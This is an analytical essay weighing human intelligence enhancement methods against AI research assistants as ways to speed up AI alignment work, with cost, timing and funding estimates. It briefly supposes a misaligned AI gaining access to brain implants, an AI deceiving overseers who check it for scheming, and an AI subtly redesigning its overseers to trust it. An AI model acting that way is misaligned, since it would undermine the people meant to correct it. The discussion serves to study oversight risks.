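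He also argues that a small chance of success is worth a lot when the stakes are human survival. Suppose enhanced people could end the danger 40 years from now instead of 50, and that AGI would be fatal if it came first. With a 5% chance of AGI each year, the ten-year improvement would be worth

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percentage points of survival.

With a 10% yearly chance, the benefit would be about 1 point. This result is very sensitive to the forecast. A median wait of four years implies a yearly chance of about 16%, which reduces the benefit to less than a tenth of a point. All these figures assume that enhanced people would certainly succeed.

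Benson-Tilsen also argues that a pause only postpones the danger unless people use the time to find a way out, so bringing that way out forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause a year longer. A credible plan to produce abler people might also make a pause easier to sustain. Companies justify building AGI by promising cures and abundance, and governments could answer that human scientists would eventually deliver the same things with less risk. He presumes this effect would not be very large, because many developers want money, power or status. Patients who need a cure this decade would also not want to wait for a generation of scientists to grow up.

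## Could smarter people make the danger from AI greater?

Some people with enhanced intelligence would try to make AI more capable instead of working on alignment. If enhancement helped them more than it helped alignment researchers, it would increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), considered this possibility in two essays. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives his reasons for expecting enhancement to lower existential risk, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists all the reasons he could think of for expecting the opposite. He rejects many of these but admits that some give him "real pause".

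Both essays assume that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody first solves alignment, and that alignment is extremely hard. Someone more hopeful about alignment would worry less about speeding up AI, but would also see less need for enhancement.

### Would abler people choose the safer side?

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord devised for debates about enhancement. Making people less intelligent would presumably not protect humanity from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. Both premises are open to doubt. A world with fewer brilliant computer scientists might take longer to build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen also concedes in the second essay that a rapid change in either direction could make laws and institutions work less well, because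 they have adapted to people as they are.

Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter people would recognise the danger sooner. Most leaders of AI research do not want to die, he reasons, so they would stop if they understood what they were building. People easily deceive themselves about dangers that seem abstract and distant, but understanding can make a danger feel concrete. For example, nobody can see a virus, but almost anyone would recoil from a needle just used on a person with HIV. He adds that if many obviously smarter people said AGI was too dangerous to build, AI researchers could no longer dismiss such warnings as ignorance.

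A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that intelligence does little for "strategic competence", roughly the ability to see what most needs doing. The commenter estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 (other estimates in the same exchange range from 1 million to 7.5 million), and observes that nearly all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to reduce the risk from AI. But almost nobody at any level of ability works on AI risk, so the observation doesn't show whether smarter people are more or less likely to do so.

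Experts can disagree about AI risk even when they are very able and have studied the question for years. Christiano would pause progress in frontier AI algorithms, while Erdil thinks it is too early to do so. Recognising the danger also doesn't remove the reasons for racing. OpenAI's leaders say they paused training of their most capable models in September 2026 and that this put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but it still released a new model in November. Even a very intelligent leader may see little point in stopping alone if they expect a competitor to continue.

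Benson-Tilsen replies that strategic competence probably requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. A higher IQ would help people with those traits achieve much more, but it would only partly compensate for lacking them. If he is right, enhancement would produce some excellent strategists and many more people who are merely good at technical problems.

Even so, enhancement could help even if most enhanced people did not choose alignment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 people work on alignment and 10,000 on making AI more capable, and that 1,050 enhanced people join them. If 50 of the newcomers choose alignment, both fields grow by 10%. If 105 do, alignment grows by 21% and capabilities research by about 9%. The newcomers only need to be more likely to choose alignment than today's researchers are, provided that both fields benefit equally from the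 same percentage growth.

High pay, however, attracts people to capabilities research, which has grown quickly despite years of public warnings. AI companies could also recruit enhanced people directly. Benson-Tilsen suspects that very able people are drawn to technical puzzles they can work on alone, and that some turn to AGI after unhappy childhoods without intellectual equals. He hopes that children with many equally able friends would be less inclined to work on AGI, but says he doesn't know whether unhappy childhoods explain 4% of cases or 40%.

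### Which research would gain more?

Benson-Tilsen divides capabilities research into "Red" research, which uses large, expensive training runs to scale up ideas that already work, and "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas, often with only an ordinary computer. Enhancement would speed up Blue research more, because Red research depends heavily on chips, electricity and money. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because new theories are much harder for inspectors to find than data centres.

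Alignment research also needs new ideas, but the two essays draw nearly opposite conclusions from this. The first essay argues that developers can build a weak AI, see what it does badly and try again, whereas they may never get a second attempt if they lose control of a sufficiently powerful AI. They therefore have to get alignment right by thinking ahead, so Benson-Tilsen expects greater intelligence to help alignment more than it helps capabilities.

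The second essay argues that the same lack of feedback makes extra intelligence less useful for alignment. Capabilities researchers can test many ideas at once, combine the ones that work and borrow from neighbouring fields, whereas progress in alignment often consists of learning why a whole class of solutions fails. Newcomers must absorb those lessons before they can contribute. Benson-Tilsen also thinks alignment depends more on patience, humility and the habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, and a higher IQ may not provide these traits.

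Which effect is larger depends on how far thought can replace experiment. Einstein's work on general relativity suggests it sometimes can, but physicists could later test his theory safely. Alignment researchers may have to rely on a theory before anyone can test it fully.

Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment would take 30 years to solve and AGI would take 20 to build. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would take 15 and 10 years. AGI would still be built before alignment was solved, and the resulting disaster would come ten years sooner. For alignment to be solved first, the speedup factor for alignment research would have to be more than 1.5 times the factor for capabilities research.

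Now suppose enhancement doubles the speed only of work limited by technical ability, which makes up 80% of capabilities research and 40% of alignment research. AGI would then take

20 × (0.2 + 0.8/2) = 12 years,

and alignment would take

30 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 24 years.

Alignment would fall further behind, even though its researchers had gained just as much ability. These percentages are also invented. If they were swapped, alignment would take 18 years and AGI 16, so alignment would still finish second, but the gap would shrink from 12 years to two.

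Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment benefits most from adding extremely able people, while capabilities research also benefits from adding many moderately able ones. If so, even weak enhancement of the whole population might help alignment proportionally more than capabilities. Raising everyone's IQ by 7.5 points would roughly triple the number of people above 130 but multiply the number above 160 by seven. But those above 160 are also the people most likely to succeed at Blue research.

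Automation may reduce the harm from adding able people to capabilities research. AI agents are already good at research that has a clear score to improve, and if they take over most of that work, enhanced people will have little to add. People would still have to judge the parts of alignment research that have no score. Enhanced people could therefore be more useful to alignment in a world with many AARs than Benson-Tilsen's comparison suggests. But automating routine experiments would also make it quicker to test new ideas from Blue research.

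#### Laws and pauses

Cognitive enhancement would probably speed up research more than regulation. Legislators need time to understand a danger and negotiate with one another, campaigners have to explain the same points to many audiences, and most of these people would not be enhanced. If researchers moved fast enough, regulators might suddenly lose control of them, which Benson-Tilsen compares to tax evasion and the pirating of films and music.

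The first essay is more optimistic about regulation because most people do not want anyone to build dangerous AI, and widely available enhancement would also make that majority better at restraining the few who try. But this would work only if enhancement spread beyond a small group of technical enthusiasts and the majority could organise quickly.

Blue research could also undermine a pause, which the slower routes to enhancement depend on most. A treaty that limited chips and large training runs would stop most Red research but leave people free to look for better algorithms. Enhanced people could find ideas that companies would use once the pause ended, or even build AGI within the treaty's limits. A pause meant to give enhanced people time would therefore have to restrict some kinds of research as well as hardware, and the limits on research would be much harder to enforce.

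Most of these harms, like the benefits, require enhanced people to arrive before transformative AI. On Patel's forecast, a child born from an embryo selected today would be too young to help either side. Fear of enhancement could have earlier effects, though this is speculative. As soon as a method looked likely to work, companies might hurry to build AGI before enhanced people could replace or stop them. A government might do the same if a rival country had a method it would not share.

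Benson-Tilsen replies to these objections that if society directs able people into dangerous work, that is a serious problem in itself, and solving it will probably take more intelligence. He also doubts the sincerity of critics who raise the problem without trying to solve it. But companies could recruit the enhanced people before those people had fixed the incentives, and a critic can sincerely object to making a problem worse without knowing how to solve it.

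### Would enhanced people keep their values?

Other people would also have to trust the enhanced people who did choose alignment. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They would only need to become capable enough to design an AI that was aligned and stayed that way, without having to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. The two accept that any group building superintelligence might put its own interests first, and that people may reasonably fear a power grab. They think their proposed safeguards, such as enhancing people slowly, could keep this risk manageable.

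Critics worry about ordinary human motives, since people seek status and power, favour their own group and rationalise what they already want to do. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* thinks superintelligent people with bad values might be even more dangerous than misaligned AI.

Able people already have these motives, but other people can usually restrain them. An ambitious scientist needs colleagues, funding and permission, and some of the people who provide them are about as clever as the scientist. A gain of a few IQ points would hardly change that, but a group far more able than everyone else might persuade or deceive the people meant to supervise it, even if its motives were no worse than average.

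Some critics also see a double standard. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust AI partly because nobody understands how it works inside, but nobody understands a human brain well enough to check its motives either. Their defenders answer that an AI may have learned only to produce good behaviour, whereas most people really care about others. That is a good reason to trust someone slightly more capable than today's best researchers, but a weaker reason to trust someone whose brain is unlike any that has existed.

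Greater intelligence would not make up for bad motives. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The superintelligent will* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His argument concerns artificial agents and does not imply that people's values change as they become cleverer. But if it also holds for people, the case for trusting enhanced researchers has to rest on their original motives and on whether the enhancement changed those motives.

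In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this approach "augmentation", which means starting with a being that has good motives and making it more intelligent. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) points out that this could magnify small flaws in the original person, or corrupt someone who began with none. Danaher imagines an enhanced person who reasons carefully and concludes that human extinction would be morally best.

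Danaher's example raises a problem even when nothing has gone wrong in the brain. People sometimes change their values for good reasons, and a smarter person might find reasons nobody else can follow. Colleagues could not easily tell whether the person had gained an insight or lost their judgement, which is much the same problem people face in deciding whether to trust an AI's alignment research. The colleagues would at least have known the researcher for years and could see what had changed.

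#### How the size and method matter

Larger enhancements could have larger side effects on character. Suppose a genetic score for intelligence correlated at just 0.05 with a tendency to manipulate others, and 2.3% of people have this tendency to a worrying degree. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise that share to about 2.6%. Adding 10 standard deviations to the score, as Benson-Tilsen hopes to do, would raise the share to 6.7%. Nobody knows whether the real correlation is positive, negative or zero.

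Drugs are the easiest enhancement to supervise, because they wear off and colleagues can compare the person's behaviour on and off them. Implants that stimulate the brain pose a greater risk, because they can change people's behaviour without their noticing, and a misaligned AI might gain access to the implants. Children whose genes were changed before birth still acquire values from family and friends, but nobody can compare their behaviour with how they were before the change.

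*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* rates the risk of altered values highest for brain emulation. The deep brain structures that matter most to a person's values are more varied than the cortex, so modelling them accurately would take more scientific work. Developers might therefore be able to reproduce a person's reasoning before their concern for others. An emulated brain could also grow larger than a skull would allow. According to a commenter on *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, brain injuries can change character dramatically, and adding abilities to an emulation might similarly disturb its self-control.

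Even if enhancement left people's values intact, it might not make them wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. IQ is the most likely target because psychologists can measure it easily. They have no comparable test of wisdom, and a commenter on his essay doubts that anyone could develop one and collect enough genetic data in time.

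The critic who fears superintelligent people with bad values proposes that a charity offer free cognitive enhancement only to those who also accept moral enhancement, such as greater empathy or less bias. The critic admits that this could be paternalistic, and that somebody would have to decide what counts as a moral improvement. More empathy might not help an overseer check an AI for scheming, because the overseer needs to resist a sympathetic story.

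### Could only safety researchers have access?

Enhancing only alignment researchers would remove most of the worry about speeding up AI capabilities. But Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone. He considers restricting it "largely infeasible", and thinks that withholding an effective method would be hard to justify morally and would cause conflict.

Some enhancement methods would be easier to restrict than others. A capabilities researcher can get caffeine or modafinil as easily as an alignment researcher can. Surgeons and regulators could keep closer control over implants, at least while only a few hospitals offered them. The owner of an emulation could decide what work each copy did.

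Genetic selection is the hardest enhancement method to reserve for safety work, because parents already use it to avoid disease and nobody can ensure that the resulting child will choose that work. *The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents should be free to choose their children's genomes, with some exceptions. A government that accepted this principle could hardly restrict selection to parents who promised to raise alignment researchers.

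Adults can also change their minds about working on safety. A company could give its alignment staff implants on the condition that they stay in safety work, but courts might not enforce the agreement, and removing the implant would not remove what the person had already learned. Safety research also overlaps with capabilities research. A better understanding of how a model learns can make it both safer and more capable, so a smarter alignment researcher could speed up AI progress without changing jobs. Temporary enhancements are the easiest to withdraw, but those now available have only small effects.

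Restricting access would also concentrate power. A small group of enhanced people who knew one another well might share the same mistakes and stop correcting them. Benson-Tilsen worries that the public would trust such a group too much, and that the group might persuade everyone to let it build AGI. Wider access would reduce this danger but would also give more help to capabilities researchers. One compromise would be to enhance several independent groups and have the other groups and experienced unenhanced researchers check each group's work. That would not prevent people from moving into capabilities research, but it would make a shared mistake easier to find.

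Unequal access to enhancement would affect alignment mainly through politics. Genetic scoring of embryos already costs up to $50,000, and if only the rich could afford enhancement, others might have good reason to distrust AI safety assessments written by enhanced people. Disputes over access could also distract governments from AI treaties.

Consent matters most for children. An embryo cannot consent, and parents who wanted a child to help save the world might pressure the child heavily. Benson-Tilsen suggests also choosing genes that make a child likely to be exceptionally healthy and sane. That might give the child a better life, but it does not replace consent, and the child would still need to be free to do something else.

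Adults can consent to enhancement, but staff at an AI laboratory might feel they had little choice. If a few people on a team worked longer hours with a drug or wrote faster with an implant, managers could expect the same from everyone. People who refused might lose promotions or leave, and they could include the cautious people a safety team particularly needs. An employee who relied on the company to maintain a brain implant might also hesitate to oppose the release of the company's next AI model. An independent doctor or clinic could provide the enhancement and keep the medical records from the employer, so that refusing or later stopping did not put anyone's job at risk.

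## How do the routes compare with spending the same effort on AI assistants?

If AI can do a whole task, an AI assistant is a better investment than a more capable person, because it is cheap, quick to copy and already available. When people still have to do part of the work, enhancement and automation can make each other more valuable. The size of this effect depends on how much of the work people still have to do, and for how long.

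### When automation makes enhancement more valuable

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl showed that adding processors speeds up a program only as far as its remaining one-at-a-time steps allow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI, treating the unfamiliar part of a job as the step that AI cannot speed up. For research, the law is

speed-up = 1 / (f/s + (1 − f)/h)

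Here f is the share of the work that AI does, measured by the time people used to spend on it. AI does this work s times faster than people did, and people do the rest h times faster than before.

Suppose AI does 90% of the work 20 times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then runs 6.9 times faster (1/(0.045 + 0.1)), and the human part takes up 69% of the time. Making people 10% faster at that part raises the speed-up to 7.4 times, about 7% more output. Before automation, the same improvement would have added only 0.9%, because that part was only a tenth of the work. If AI takes over the human part too, at the same speed, research runs 20 times faster and the gain from enhancement disappears.

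The benefit rises from 0.9% to 7% only for an enhancement that helps with just the tasks AI cannot do. A drug that made people 10% faster at everything would add 10% to research output before automation and 7% after it, though that 7% would be more research because total output would be much larger.

Better AI could produce the same 7% gain by working 25 times faster than people instead of 20, or by doing over 91% of the work instead of 90%. In METR's pilot study, a few months of progress in models made people 1.8 times as fast at one research task, so AI companies will probably achieve gains this large before most enhancements are ready. But if people must do a tenth of the work at their old speed, no AI can make the whole project more than ten times faster.

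That limit is less strict if extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general formula for the most research possible with unlimited computing power:

ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 90% of research tasks (α = 0.9) and tasks cannot substitute for one another (σ = 0), research output can reach at most ten times what people could produce alone, however much AI labour is added, as in Amdahl's law. If tasks can partly substitute for one another (σ = 0.5), the limit is a hundred times. In both cases the limit is proportional to the amount of human research labour (L), so making people 10% more productive raises it by 10%.

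In alignment research, fast execution and careful choice of experiments can plausibly substitute for each other to some extent. A team with fast agents can try fifty rough experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts that excellent choices of experiment could partly compensate for slow execution, but argues that the slowest step can still hold up the whole process. Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise says that AI's effect on a field depends on the strength of the field's bottlenecks, as well as the share of tasks AI does and its productivity at them.

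The size of the human share is unknown. *AI's most important number has never been measured* notes that published estimates come from studies of how much time people spend on tasks now, which may be much more than the work requires. The share could also shrink suddenly. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), once AI is reliable enough to do several steps in a row, firms can automate the whole chain at once, including the checks between steps. A reviewer might have a full day's work one year and very little the next. An implant that took eight years to develop would then be a poor investment even if it worked well.

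### Speed is not the main thing an overseer needs

Amdahl's law covers only how quickly people finish their part, not how well they do it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat human judgement as an element of research separate from the search through possibilities, which AI improves. Judgement is probably the more important of the two for alignment, because a team that chooses the wrong problem gains nothing from working on it 6.9 times faster.

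If a laboratory's agents submit 100 conclusions a month, ten of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 60% of errors, four errors get through each month. If automation then multiplies the number of conclusions by 6.9 and nothing else changes, about 28 get through. Reviewers who caught 70% would reduce that to about 21. These numbers are invented, but they show why better judgement can be worth having even if research finishes no sooner, since one of the seven extra errors caught might have been in the safety case for a dangerous model.

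A second AI reviewer might also catch one more error in ten at very little cost, though it would help less with errors that AI systems all tend to miss. An enhancement that made someone faster but no more careful could even let more errors through.

### The routes side by side

The chances in the table come from the rule for lead times, applied once with a median wait for transformative AI of 4 years and once with 14. They assume that the method works.

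| Route | Gain shown in healthy people | Lead time | Chance of arriving first | Cost | Researchers reached | Help with oversight | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs | About 0.2 SD on simple tests | 3 months | 96%; 99% | Low | Most who want them | Perhaps steadier attention | Overconfidence, lost sleep |
| Scalp stimulation (tDCS) | 0.19 SD on working memory, with training | About 3 months | 96%; 99% | Low | Most who want it | None shown | Wasted time |
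| Headset that monitors attention | Untested | 1 year | 84%; 95% | Low | Most who want it | Could prompt breaks | Surveillance by employers |
| Implant for controlling a computer | None | 8 years | 25%; 67% | Surgery, no price yet | A few volunteers | Very little | Infection, influence by AI |
| A million links within one brain | None | 25 years | 1%; 29% | Unknown | A few volunteers | Possibly large | Brain damage, altered judgement |
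| Whole brain emulation | None | 22 years | 2%; 34% | Tens of billions of dollars, then $40,000 an hour | About 20 copies on 1% of the world's AI processors | Fast review by a known person | Altered character, faster AI progress |
| Embryo selection | None measured; 5 to 7 IQ points predicted | 16 to 26 years | 1–6%; 28–45% | Up to $50,000 a couple, plus IVF | Probably none so far | Small | No consent from the child |
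| Adult gene editing | None | 20 years | 3%; 37% | Unknown | A few volunteers | Possibly large | DNA damage |
| Engineered genomes | None; 50 IQ points predicted | 26 to 36 years | 0.2–1%; 17–28% | Perhaps $100,000 a genome | Thousands, if parents want it | Possibly large | Unknown side effects |
| AI assistants, for comparison | 1.8 times the speed on one task, newer model against older | None | Already here | $4 to $22 an agent-hour | Everyone | Catch some errors, share others | Mistakes people cannot see |

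With a four-year wait, only the first three routes are more likely than not to arrive in time, and none of them has made anyone a better researcher in a trial. The methods that might do so arrive too late in at least 97% of cases.

A longer wait changes the ranking. Engineered genomes might add 3.3 SD. Multiplying that by the chance that they arrive first gives at most 0.04 SD with a four-year wait, well below methylphenidate's effect on simple tests. With a 14-year wait, it gives 0.6 to 0.9 SD, several times the drug's effect. This calculation is crude because it treats ten people who each gain a little as equal to one who gains a lot, and Benson-Tilsen would object that the rarest abilities are worth far more than that. It also ignores the considerable chance that nobody can make engineered genomes work.

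### Cheaper ways to get more human judgement

In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment research, and another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical parts of the field. These estimates come largely from organisations' team pages and LinkedIn, and leave out people who do safety research alongside other work, so the true numbers could be considerably higher. There is no good count for 2026. In March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* estimates that the United States alone had about 519,000 AI development workers that month, though most presumably do not work on the most advanced models.

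There are 600 technical safety researchers, and their number has been growing by about 21% a year. An enhancement that made all of them 10% more productive would be equivalent to hiring 60 more, which is how many the field adds in six months at that rate.

Recruitment could also raise the level of ability in the field. If the bell curve for IQ held worldwide, about 250,000 people would already score 160 or more. Even if the real number is a tenth of that, it is many times the size of the field. Persuading a few hundred of them to work on alignment would do more than any weak enhancement, and they could start within a year or two. They would need training, and many would turn out to have no talent for the subject or not to like it. Recruitment almost certainly cannot supply anyone at Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 SD above the mean.

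Training a newcomer is fairly cheap. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) describes a ten-week research fellowship in AI safety that gives each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, about $30,000 in total, plus housing, meals and travel. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Figures for other programmes are rougher. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and relies partly on subjective judgement about who counts as working in the field.

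The field has plenty of applicants but too few experienced people to supervise them. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows should finish in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers employed in 2025. Each MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and needs about 100 mentors, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who can already work independently, which newcomers take years to learn. Research managers and senior operations staff are also scarce, and one good head of operations may let an organisation take on several more researchers.

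Enhancement would not solve this shortage, because a drug or an implant cannot give a junior researcher ten years of experience. It would be most useful to senior researchers, but they could gain time more simply by handing over administration and routine coding.

Better tools and working conditions can also help people already in the job. Software that shows which assumptions ten papers share would help reviewers of any ability. If reviewers spent an hour a week, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week, looking for planted errors, a laboratory could learn which of them miss the most. Perhaps a quarter of American adults sleep poorly. If safety researchers are similar, a manager who stopped scheduling late-night model launches might improve their attention more than a prescription drug would, though nobody has tested this on people who check AI research.

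### Who is paying for enhancement?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs grants from donors such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, held a funding round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" in 2026. The round's budget was $2 million to $4 million, the same as for the fund's climate change and animal welfare rounds, and about a tenth of what the fund expected to distribute that year. The fund argues that greater human intelligence would give people another way to keep pace with AI. It expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November, but does not appear to have done so by 5 December. The final total could exceed the budget, since the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists several rounds that exceeded theirs, including the main round of 2024, which distributed $19.86 million against an estimate of $5 million to $15 million.

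In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, Benson-Tilsen, an adviser on the enhancement round, favours genetic methods and work on their technical obstacles. He would also like better tests for real gains in intelligence, and analysis of whether brain interfaces could produce such gains. He would recommend emulation only if convinced it is safe. Software tools could qualify in principle, but they would face "a large burden of proof", so little of the round's money is likely to go to AI assistants.

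Foresight Institute has also become more selective. It announced in 2025, on its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* page, that the programme was changing focus and would support only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

At the rates in Anthropic's experiments, $3 million would pay for about 136,000 agent-hours, including the cost of processors. The same sum could instead pay for ten specialists for a year, or about 100 MATS stipends and computing budgets. The agents would provide by far the most hours. But AI companies are already spending billions of dollars to improve their models, so another $3 million would make no noticeable difference there, whereas it is a large sum for research on enhancement. A donor who prefers AI assistants can do more by paying for what companies may neglect, such as benchmarks for alignment failures, or computing time for independent researchers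 who audit the companies' models.

#### An estimate for emulation

The 2026 memo on whole brain emulation is unusual in estimating how much existential risk a donation would prevent. The estimate is for $100 million spent before human-level AI arrives. The author assumes that emulation can help only if governments agree to a worldwide pause at that point. Far more capable AI could then redo most of the work done beforehand, so the donation would bring emulation forward by only 0.3 months, or about nine days.

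Those nine days matter only if the pause would have collapsed during them. If the pause is very stable, emulation arrives anyway, and if it is very fragile, it ends too early in either case. The nine days are worth most when the pause lasts 12 months on average, the same time that emulation takes:

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

The memo uses 0.3%, because the timing is unlikely to be so convenient. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful, a 10% chance that geopolitics would permit the pause, and a reduction in existential risk of 10 percentage points if both are true and emulation arrives in time:

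0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 3 in a million

The memo estimates that smaller donations save more time per dollar. In its estimates, $10 million saves half as much time as $100 million, which makes it five times as cost-effective, and $1 billion is a sixth as cost-effective as $100 million.

Every number in this calculation is a guess, and the author describes it as deliberately very stylised. Raising both of the 10% chances to 50% would make the result 25 times as large. The estimate also leaves out any use for emulations after superintelligence arrives. There is no comparable figure for AARs or for training researchers, so the estimate can't be used to rank emulation against them. It still makes a large emulation programme look hard to justify on these grounds, when $100 million could instead pay for 4.5 million agent-hours or about 3,300 fellowships.

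### Which should come first?

Enhancement could still help if it arrives after AI becomes very capable. AI could speed up neuroscience and genetics, and so help enhance people while there is still time to affect what happens next.

Biology has many steps that faster thinking cannot speed up. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing those tasks 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. If AI did the laboratory work 20 times faster, the drug would still take 6.2 years.

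The same AI would also speed up AI research. Under the lead-time rule, the chance that a route arrives first depends only on the ratio of its lead time to the median wait. An implant with an eight-year lead time has a 25% chance if the median wait is four years, and it would still have a 25% chance if AI halved both. But AI research is mostly done on computers, so it would probably speed up more than work on the implant. If the lead time fell to six years and the wait to two, the implant's chance would fall to 12.5%.

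Without a slowdown in AI progress, help from AI probably makes enhancement less likely to arrive in time. A short pause after human-level AI arrives would favour emulation, which is close to useless before then. Emulation is among the slowest routes today, but it might take only 7 to 20 months if human-level AI did the analysis, because no step requires waiting for a child to grow up or following a patient for years. Embryo selection would still take at least 16 years.

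This order would let an AI help redesign its overseers, which is risky if people want enhancement because they cannot tell whether that AI is trustworthy. Trials could show whether a treatment raised test scores or caused seizures, but they would be much worse at detecting a slight increase in people's willingness to believe the AI. Developers could reduce the risk by using older, weaker models and by testing the treatment first on people who had no part in supervising AI, but both precautions would take time.

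### What to fund

If transformative AI is likely within about four years, nearly all the money should go to AARs and the people who supervise them: better benchmarks, independent audits, experienced managers and tools for reviewers. A small amount could settle whether any existing enhancement helps. A trial with 720 people could detect an effect as small as methylphenidate's average. It would cost about $430,000 if it paid each participant $150 an hour to look for planted defects for four hours. Implants, emulation and genetic methods would need a different justification, such as treating disease.

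If the wait is 14 years or more, it makes sense to spend more on enhancement, starting with obstacles that several methods share or that money alone could remove. One is the lack of a test that detects real improvement in reasoning and that people cannot beat by practising. Another is the difficulty of producing the correct pattern of chemical marks on the DNA of lab-grown eggs and sperm. Training new researchers would also be more worthwhile, because they would have time to become senior. AI assistants would still be worth funding because they would help with the biology too.

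A pause strengthens the case for enhancement because it gives slow routes more time and, if it holds AI at its present level, leaves people the part of the research that AI cannot do. Abler people would then keep adding their 7% or more instead of losing that advantage when the next model arrives. What donors should do now depends on when the pause begins. If it began after human-level AI, that AI could quickly redo most of today's preparatory work on emulation, as the memo assumes. If it began earlier, that work would not become obsolete, and a method already tested in animals might be years closer to use. In either case, anyone counting on genetic methods during a pause would want the safest of them in use before it started, because the children need time to grow up.
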